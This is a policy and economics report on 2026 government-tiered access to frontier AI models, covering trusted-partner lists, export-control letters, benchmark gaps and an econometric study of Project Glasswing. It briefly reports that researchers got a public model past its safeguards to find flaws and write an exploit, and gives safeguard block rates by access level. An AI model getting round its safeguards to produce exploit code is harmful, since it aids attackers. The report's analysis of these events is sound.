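# Economic Consequences of Government-Tiered Access to Frontier AI Models Across Firms

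## How access to the strongest models came to depend on government approval

Government-tiered access to frontier AI means that a government has a say in which companies may use the most capable AI models before everyone else, or use versions that nobody else gets. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. In the United States, the arrangement dates from June 2026. The newest models had become so good at finding software flaws that officials and AI companies worried about hacking and did not want to release them to everyone at once. The two main companies involved are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

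A model that can find flaws in software can usually also write software, draft contracts and work through a company's accounts. So restricting a model to a list of companies for security reasons also gives those companies a better tool than competitors that are not on the list. This report calls a company on such a list an approved firm (official documents use the term "trusted partner") and a company that may use only the models open to everyone an excluded firm. The effects of this division on productivity, competition, new firms, wages and bargaining power mostly have to be inferred. The only direct evidence comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The rest comes from studies of generative AI in general, from older technologies that reached only some firms, and from economic theory.

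### From a private list to a presidential order

Anthropic itself chose the first organizations to get access. On April 7, 2026, it disclosed a model called Mythos but declined to release it publicly (InfoQ, 2026). Instead, through Project Glasswing, it offered Mythos to about 50 partners, including large technology, cloud, cybersecurity and financial firms, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. By early June, Anthropic was adding about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI also chose the members of Daybreak, a similar consortium for its own cybersecurity model.

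On June 2, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns the defense of government networks, but Section 3 affects access to AI models. In that section, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models." Within the same 60 days, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework for the developers of such models. A developer taking part could ask the government whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with the government to pick the trusted partners that get it early. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or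 permits for new AI models.

The government's 30 days under Trump's order come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners," though press accounts usually describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may then have the model to themselves, and that head start is the interval that matters for competition between firms. The order also does not say who qualifies as a partner or how to apply. The stated purposes are secure innovation and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and elsewhere in the order Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. The order does not define a covered frontier model either, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

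### The export-control letter

The 60-day timetable lasted ten days. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5, with fewer of these safeguards, went to Glasswing partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would switch off both models for all customers. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

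The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce tells a company that particular transactions need a license. Mayer Brown describes the letter's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown read the letter as treating an AI model itself as controlled technology for the first time, and as treating remote use of the model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, however, the department had said that using software over a network without receiving the code was not an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce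 power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. One Fable customer has already sued.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the letter. They had got Fable 5 to point out several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic reran the cases on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a stake in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also found no risk that other public models lacked, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). If they are right, the government took a model off the market over abilities that anyone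 could get elsewhere. A restriction can therefore deprive firms of a model's ordinary uses, which are what matter economically, while doing little to reduce danger.

### About twenty customers

On June 25 Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release. A day later OpenAI launched the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, for roughly 20 customers. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that the government had approved each of them individually. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees in a memo that approval was going "customer by customer,"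 according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI did not name the customers, but it said publicly that this sort of process should not become the long-term default.

Also on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. He exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5, so for a few days government-approved organizations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use Fable 5.

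Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier, which stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and a share of its computing power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and on July 8 Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI scheduled it for July 9. By then, its 20 or so approved customers had had exclusive access to Sol for 13 days.

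### The unpublished framework

CNBC reported on July 17 that government control over access would continue beyond the June lists. Its article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter. One said that future rollouts through programs such as Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval of the partners. A person also said that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched that week, would decide which companies may use new models. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for June because the sources are anonymous. Also, the clearinghouse that Trump ordered in Section 2 is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and the section doesn't mention choosing customers.

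The agencies finished their framework in early August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it from people whom officials briefed at staff-level meetings on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

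The framework exempts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. This exemption is probably the most valuable part of the framework for excluded firms. A firm's outside option is what it gets if a negotiation fails, which here is usually the best unrestricted model. Open-weight models that have already been released stay available however tight the lists become for closed models.

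The framework did not settle who the trusted partners are. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* that nobody could say which organizations would qualify, or whether foreign governments might. By early September, a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026) observed in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as highly sought after among American companies and said outsiders knew little about it. The text was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

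### The autumn releases

In the autumn, at least publicly, access to the strongest models depended mostly on the companies' own programs. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to organizations in its Daybreak Access program, and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI limited those abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

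Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same month and classed it as a "Covered Model," its own category, which has no formal connection to the order's "covered frontier model." AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, explained that Covered Models come with extra data-retention, safety-review and access rules wherever customers buy them. On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone, and Mythos 5.2, the same model without the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the three ways to get access to Mythos 5.2: a verification program for security work, another for the life sciences, and a security product for large customers. A company that wants the model for ordinary software or office work cannot get it.

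Neither launch came with a government-approved list like the one OpenAI had announced for GPT-5.6. If officials vetted the names, as CNBC's July report would imply, they did it out of public view. As of December 2026, any firm can buy the general abilities of the strongest released models. The closed tier consists mainly of their hacking and biology abilities, plus any early access to the next release. The order remains in force, and the June letter is a precedent for what Commerce may do when it objects to a release.

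### Voluntary, or a license in practice

The White House has consistently denied that it approves model releases. Citing Section 3(c) of the order, an official told Axios in July that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release. This is a fair reading of the order's text. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, published the day the order was signed, also concluded that it imposed no license requirement, mandatory test or government veto.

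The government created a voluntary review, then ten days later used a different power to force a company's newest models off the market. Two weeks after that, it asked a rival company to limit a launch, and the rival agreed, although it had planned to open the model to everyone. Critics argue that any request from the same officials now carries an unstated threat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from a think tank friendly to technology companies, called the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime on the day GPT-5.6 went to its 20 customers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the other side of American politics, makes the fuller argument that the president now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early, and decides when the public may have it.

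Section 3(c) provides only that nothing in that section authorizes a licensing requirement, and in Section 5 Trump expressly preserved whatever authority agencies have from other laws. The Center for American Progress, which sees the June 12 letter as a stark contradiction of Section 3(c), and the White House, which cites the section as a bar on licensing, both read too much into it. Commerce claimed such authority from other laws. Whether it had that authority is a separate question, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any permit system without plausible backing in statute.

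The facts favor the critics for June and early July. Anthropic openly referred to "the US government's approval on June 26," and OpenAI said it had limited its launch at the government's request and shared the participants' names. Lutnick's second letter was a list with legal force. For the months since, the claim of a standing license depends on the anonymous CNBC sources and on the reasonable guess that June's events still influence companies.

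For a firm that wants the next model early, what the approval process lacks matters more than whether it is called licensing. A licensing law would normally come with criteria, an application form and some way to appeal, but the trusted-partner list has none of these in public. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a firm left off the list cannot use the order as grounds to sue.

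### Four ways to sort customers

"Tiered access" covers at least four practices, all of which occurred in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's customers were on a government list. Glasswing in April was a company's own list, as Mythos 5.2's verification programs are now. The two kinds of list differ economically in who benefits from approving a customer. An AI company picking its own partners will tend to favor good customers, useful testers and firms whose endorsement it wants, while officials answer to security agencies and respond to political pressure.

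The June 12 letter made access depend on nationality, so access can differ within a firm as well as between firms. An American company may have engineers in Toronto or foreign citizens in its head office. The letter also affected governments. The European Union lost access to Mythos within days of Anthropic offering it in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

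The fourth way is price, the oldest and least controversial. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8, the model below it. A high price also excludes firms, but any firm that thinks the model is worth the money can get access, and the money goes to the AI company. Firms can't buy a place on an approved list. If a place is worth something, the approved firm keeps the gain as a rent, meaning extra profit it earns because others are kept out, unless the supplier charges for access to the list. So far Anthropic has not. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output.

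### What decides the economic effect

Five features largely determine how much a tier affects the firms inside and outside it. The tier gap is how much more capable the restricted model is than the best model open to everyone, on a stated test. Exclusivity is the share of would-be customers kept out of the restricted tier. Lead time is how long approved firms have a model before excluded firms get it or an equivalent. The other two are how firms are selected and what they may use the model for. The three best-documented cases differ on nearly all five.

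| | Glasswing, from April 7 | GPT-5.6 Sol preview, from June 26 | Mythos 5.2, from November 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier gap | Mythos against the best public models of April | A new flagship against its public predecessors | Cybersecurity and biology only; otherwise the same model as Fable 5.2 |
| Who got in | About 50 partners, later about 150 more | About 20 customers | Approved security and life-sciences organizations |
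| Lead time | 63 days, until Fable 5 first appeared | 13 days | Open-ended |
| Rule of selection | Anthropic's choice | Government approval, name by name | Application to Anthropic |

The Sol preview had the strictest access limits and was the shortest, at 13 days. Having a better model for 13 days seems unlikely to reshape an industry unless such previews become routine and always include the same firms. Mythos 5.2, by contrast, offers a permanent advantage, but a retailer or an insurer would hardly notice it outside its security department.

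Limits on permitted uses can shrink any of these gaps. Anthropic gave partners Mythos to find and fix flaws in software. A bank that may use the model only for that gets safer systems and perhaps a smaller security bill, but its loan officers and analysts use the same tools as those at rival banks. If the bank may use the model for anything, it gains an advantage over its rivals in every task at which the restricted model is better.

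## How large the gap between tiers is and how long it lasts

The size of the gap between tiers depends on the task, because a restricted model gives approved firms an edge only in tasks where that model beats the ones everyone can buy. For Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Glasswing partners got in April, the gap was wide for one kind of hacking and close to zero for almost everything else that testers measured.

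### The same model on different tests

The most useful comparison is in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The report is mainly about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but CAISI also ran the same tests on Mythos Preview and two American models on general sale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

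One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of possible steps, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker likes, that the model achieves across all 41 flaws. The other tests are more like school exams or programming jobs.

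| CAISI's test (scores in percent) | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported bugs | 89.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 75.3 |
| FrontierScience: olympiad science problems | 83.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
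| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 92.9 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |

On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview beat the best public model by 16.5 points, about ten times the standard error of the difference. On the other five tests it was at most 3.5 points ahead, and on two it was behind. Given CAISI's error margins, any of those five differences could be due to chance.

The size of the gap also depends on whether a firm can switch providers. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.8 was 19 points behind. An excluded firm that had built everything on Claude was therefore much worse off than one that could switch to OpenAI.

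The table understates the gap for hacking. CAISI switched off the developers' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the versions ordinary customers get restrict high-risk hacking tasks. A company testing its own software with the public GPT-5.5 therefore could not have used all of that model's ability.

CAISI's tests don't cover office work, so the evidence there is indirect. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes it as second only to Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of long business projects that end in spreadsheets, presentations and memos. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute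 (UK AISI), put it significantly below the newest American models at hacking. A model can evidently be close to the best at office work but well behind at hacking, so the gap between tiers on ExploitBench is a poor guide to the gap in office work.

General indexes also show little gap between restricted models and those on sale. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in June's restricted preview, scores 161.1. That is 2.4 points above its predecessor, the standard GPT-5.5, but slightly below the premium version, GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been on sale since April and scores 161.7. Fable 5, which the government's letter took off the market in June, scores 162.5. The differences between Sol and these three models are all within the index's margin of error, which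 is roughly three points either way for each model.

### When an average hides a jump

But an average can hide a large jump in one skill, as happened with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces some of the early confusion to benchmarks on which the best models already scored close to the maximum. Such tests can't show a gap even if there is one. The same is true of the three math tests in CAISI's assessment, on which every model scored 95% or more.

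ExploitBench's average score understates the gap at its highest level, arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. According to the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*, Mythos Preview reached that level with 18 different bugs and GPT-5.5 with one. A security team that needs a complete attack to prove that a flaw is serious would care about that difference rather than the average scores of 57 and 41.

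The gap was much smaller on other, easier hacking tests. On an academic benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, Mosk reports, the restricted model, Mythos Preview, produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. On UK AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, with 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

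The same thing might happen in ordinary commercial work. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack. The skill came from better reasoning about code and more ability to work unsupervised. A modest general improvement pushed one ability over a threshold, and it might do the same for, say, closing a company's books without supervision. Firms that depend on that ability would then face a far larger gap than any index measures. Nobody has shown such a jump for ordinary business tasks, but indexes do seem to miss things that matter. In November Epoch AI graded models by hand on tasks from its own research work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index.

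### Turning a gap into a lead time

A gap in points means little to a business until someone turns it into time. The simplest way is to divide it by the speed at which the best models improve. Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In its November newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch scored Fable 5.2 at 174 and the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 169. Both are on general sale, so this is not a tier gap, but the numbers show the method:

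lead time = 5 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.36 years, or a little over four months.

The four-month estimate assumes that progress stays on trend, that a point means the same everywhere on the scale, and that public models advance as fast as the frontier. Before reasoning models appeared, the index rose by only 6 points a year, and at that pace the same gap would last ten months. Progress also comes in jumps, so a single gap can close much sooner or later than the four-month average. About a week after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up.

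Epoch AI's own data provide a check on this method. Epoch found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones. Dividing by 14 points per year gives a lag of almost seven months. When Epoch compared models day by day, the lag was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the older closed model, and four months if the closed model only had to be not significantly better. The division therefore probably overestimates the lag.

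The other method uses cost. An excluded firm can sometimes match a restricted model by spending more on a public one, for example by letting it work longer or make several attempts. Suppose that this costs five times as much. Epoch estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. The gap then closes when 13 to the power of *t* equals 5, with *t* in years:

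*t* = ln 5 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months.

The result depends heavily on the estimate that costs fall 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold a year, on one math test, to 1,000-fold. A fivefold gap would last more than 16 months at the slowest rate and less than three at the fastest. UK AISI's cost figures show a similar spread on a small scale. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost about two and a half times less than Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, almost exactly as a 13-fold yearly fall predicts. But the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about 45 times less than Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it, while the same trend predicts a factor of three.

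The cost method also assumes that some public model can do the job. Extra spending may not help with the 17 bugs that separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 at ExploitBench's top level. The method measures the cost of matching a fixed standard, not of keeping up as the best models improve. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that list prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but show almost no trend for flagships. A firm can get last year's best quality for much less money, but it has to keep paying a flagship price if it wants this year's best.

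### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

The best open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, so open-weight models now trail the frontier by nearly the same amount as China does. Recent estimates of the lag range from about three to ten months.

The most careful work on hacking is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. This lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months on October 16, when the best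 open-weight model at hacking was Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag in general ability is at the low end. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which is a lag of six months. It had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

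Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds across 17 benchmarks that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more than makers of closed ones. A business's own problems are more like a private test, so the longer lags are probably the better guide for an excluded firm that plans to use open-weight models.

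These models may also be released less freely in future. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it created its own access tier by withholding the weights because of the hacking risk and giving selected security partners access first (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026; *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Epoch counted the model as open-weight by mid-October, so the delay was at most about two months.

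### How these lags compare with the restrictions

An approved firm's lead ends as soon as the supplier opens the model to everyone, a competitor sells an equal model, or an equal open-weight model appears. Which comes first has varied by case.

OpenAI closed the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol by releasing the model to the public after a 13-day preview. That is far shorter than any estimate of how long open-weight models lag behind, so excluded firms could only wait or use the public models that were nearly as good. Such previews could still add up if the same firms got them every time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23 and GPT-5.6 to the public 77 days later. With a 13-day preview in every cycle of that length, those firms would have the newer model to themselves about one day in six.

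OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on sale 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, closed the gap with Mythos Preview on most general abilities. In CAISI's table, GPT-5.5 was clearly behind only on ExploitBench and on fixing reported bugs, where it trailed by 8.6 points. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released publicly on May 28 (day 51), came close to Mythos Preview on bug fixing. The gap had been wider before GPT-5.5. On UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, the older GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. The partners' actual lead was also longer than the official dates suggest, because Anthropic said at the launch that many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. They were probably ahead on most general abilities for more than a month. For comparison, Fable 5 first appeared on day 63 and returned permanently on day 85.

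The lead has lasted longest in the ability to build attacks, because Anthropic still reserves that ability for vetted customers. A lag of four to seven months would mean that open-weight models matched April's Mythos Preview between August and November. The evidence on whether they did is mixed. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench in August, close to Mythos Preview's 57.2, but Z.ai ran that test itself. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai's figure for the older GLM-5.2 was 24.4, three points above CAISI's. Z.ai also conceded that its model was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them deeply. UK AISI warned in July that the lag it measured did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat April's jump.

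Both conversions measure how long one particular model stays ahead. A firm that has caught up with April's model is still behind the approved firms, which have since moved on to Mythos 5 and 5.2. If each new model goes to the same firms first, their lead never closes, though it may stay the same size. For hacking, they would keep a lead of about half a year over anyone who relies on open-weight models.

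### Models that nobody can buy

All these figures compare models that people outside the developer could test. Epoch AI warns that its index may understate the gap between open and closed models because the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before its partners did, and Mosk's list of the twelve launch partners includes Anthropic.

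A developer with a model that no customer has yet can renew the gap between approved and excluded firms whenever it likes, since its next restricted model may be ready by the time the last one reaches the public. The model does not widen the gap while only the developer has it. Government review could lengthen that period, because the 30 days come before any trusted partner gets the model. The framework's limits on access for the developer's own staff would reduce the developer's advantage but not remove it.

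## What happened when thirteen firms got a restricted model first

Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London measured the effect of Project Glasswing by counting the software flaws that firms published before and after thirteen of them got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The thirteen firms' count more than doubled compared with Chinese firms, which Anthropic does not sell to. It rose by about 40% compared with large firms elsewhere, which could buy Anthropic's public models, but this estimate is much less certain.

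### Who got the model and on what terms

The twelve launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. According to *Project Glasswing*, the program's web page, Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software. IBM, the thirteenth firm in Mosk's study, announced on May 19 that it had joined. For the June expansion, Anthropic looked for organizations whose software a great many others rely on. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

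Partners could use Mythos Preview on open-source software as well as their own. It cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Fable 5. But Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if split equally among the first 50 or so partners. So the partners got both a better model and credits to run it heavily, and Mosk's data can't separate the effects of the two.

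In October Anthropic expanded its verification program for security work, and teams can now apply for one of three levels of access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. At the lowest level of access they blocked 46. At the middle level they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

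### How Mosk measured the effect

Most publicly disclosed software flaws get an identifier in an international list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Mosk took all 176,384 flaws that appeared there between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 that appeared only in China's national database, and assigned each to the firms whose products it affects. A flaw in Windows counts as Microsoft's no matter who found it.

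The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and several makers of home routers. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, so none of them could join Glasswing at any point. Mosk used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one over the same period. The regression is

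log(1 + *N*<sub>it</sub>) = *α*<sub>i</sub> + *δ*<sub>t</sub> + *β* (Glasswing<sub>i</sub> × Post<sub>t</sub>) + *ε*<sub>it</sub>

Here *N*<sub>it</sub> is the number of flaws that firm *i* published in month *t*. The term *α*<sub>i</sub> captures whatever stays constant about a firm, such as Microsoft always publishing more flaws than a router maker. The term *δ*<sub>t</sub> captures whatever affects all firms in a given month, and *ε*<sub>it</sub> is what the equation leaves unexplained. Glasswing × Post equals 1 for the thirteen firms from the month they got access (April, or May for IBM) and 0 otherwise. So *β* measures how much faster their disclosures grew than those of the Chinese firms. The data cover 280 firms from October 2025 to September 2026.

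Mosk used logarithms because the firms differ so much in size. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm published about 29 flaws a month, compared with 0.6 for the average Chinese firm. The method assumes that, without Glasswing, the number of published flaws would have grown by the same percentage in both groups.

The estimate of *β* is 0.784 log points, an increase of about 120% (*e*^0.784 ≈ 2.19). For a firm that started at 29.2 flaws a month, that is about 36 more a month ((1 + 29.2) × (2.19 − 1)).

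Adding 1 to *N* avoids taking the logarithm of zero but distorts the comparison. If every firm doubled its disclosures, log(1 + *N*) would rise much more at Microsoft than at a firm that publishes one flaw every two months, and the estimated effect of Mythos would include some of that difference. Mosk therefore also ran a Poisson regression, which works on the counts directly, and found an even larger effect, roughly a tripling. But a Poisson regression gives more weight to firms with many flaws, and by this summer Google and Microsoft accounted for about 70% of the thirteen firms' combined increase.

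### Checks on the headline estimate

To see when the change began, Mosk used an event study, which estimates the gap between the two groups month by month. The gaps are measured relative to February 2026, the last month before the launch partners started using the model. The gap was 0.36 in the month before official access, when the launch partners already had the model, then 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months of access, and between 0.48 and 1.06 after that. In the earlier months it ranged from −0.48 to 0.03. None of those estimates was statistically different from zero, but they are noisy enough to hide a slow drift. Over a longer window, starting in January 2024, the Glasswing firms pulled ahead by about 1.8% a month. Allowing for that trend lowers the estimate to 0.687, about a doubling.

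Mosk also ran a placebo test by pretending that the launch had happened a year earlier. If the Glasswing firms tended to pull ahead every spring, for example, the test would show an effect too. The estimate was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The usual standard errors can be too small when the treated group is a handful of very large firms, so Mosk used a test by the econometricians Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller. It estimates the effect separately for each of the thirteen firms against all the Chinese ones, then tests whether the average of the thirteen estimates differs from zero, given how much they vary. If Glasswing had no effect, the chance of getting such a result would be about 0.2%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 40% more disclosures to about 240% more. Dropping any single firm leaves the estimate between 0.691 (without Google) and 0.872 (without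 the Linux Foundation).

The increase included high-impact flaws, which can do more damage than the median flaw. These rose to about two and a half times their earlier number, or 23 more per firm each month. Memory errors, which AI finds easily because a crash confirms them, roughly doubled, and so did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The firms don't seem to have been clearing a backlog. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change.

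Splitting the finds by who made them makes the headline estimate harder to attribute to Mythos. Finds credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 per firm a month to 32, which is the best evidence that Mythos itself mattered. But reports from outside rose from 18 to 54, accounting for about two fifths of the total increase, a larger share than the internal finds. Outsiders didn't have Mythos unless they worked for Anthropic or another partner. Many were probably using public AI models, and the headline estimate would include their work.

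### The comparison with firms that could buy public models

Mosk's second comparison group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe, Intel and Meta. These are closer to the firms that tiered access would exclude, because an American company left off a list can still buy the best public models, while a Chinese company can't buy Anthropic's. The estimate relative to this group is 0.339, or about 40%. With the usual standard errors, the confidence interval runs from a slight fall to a doubling. The Ibragimov–Müller test gives stronger evidence of an effect, with a p-value of about 0.03.

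| Comparison | Estimate (log points) | Change in published flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms, October 2025 to September 2026 | 0.784 | +119% |
| The same, allowing for an earlier trend from January 2024 | 0.687 | +99% |
| The same as the first, with a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, October 2025 to May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |
| Placebo launch in April 2025, Chinese firms | −0.034 | −3% |

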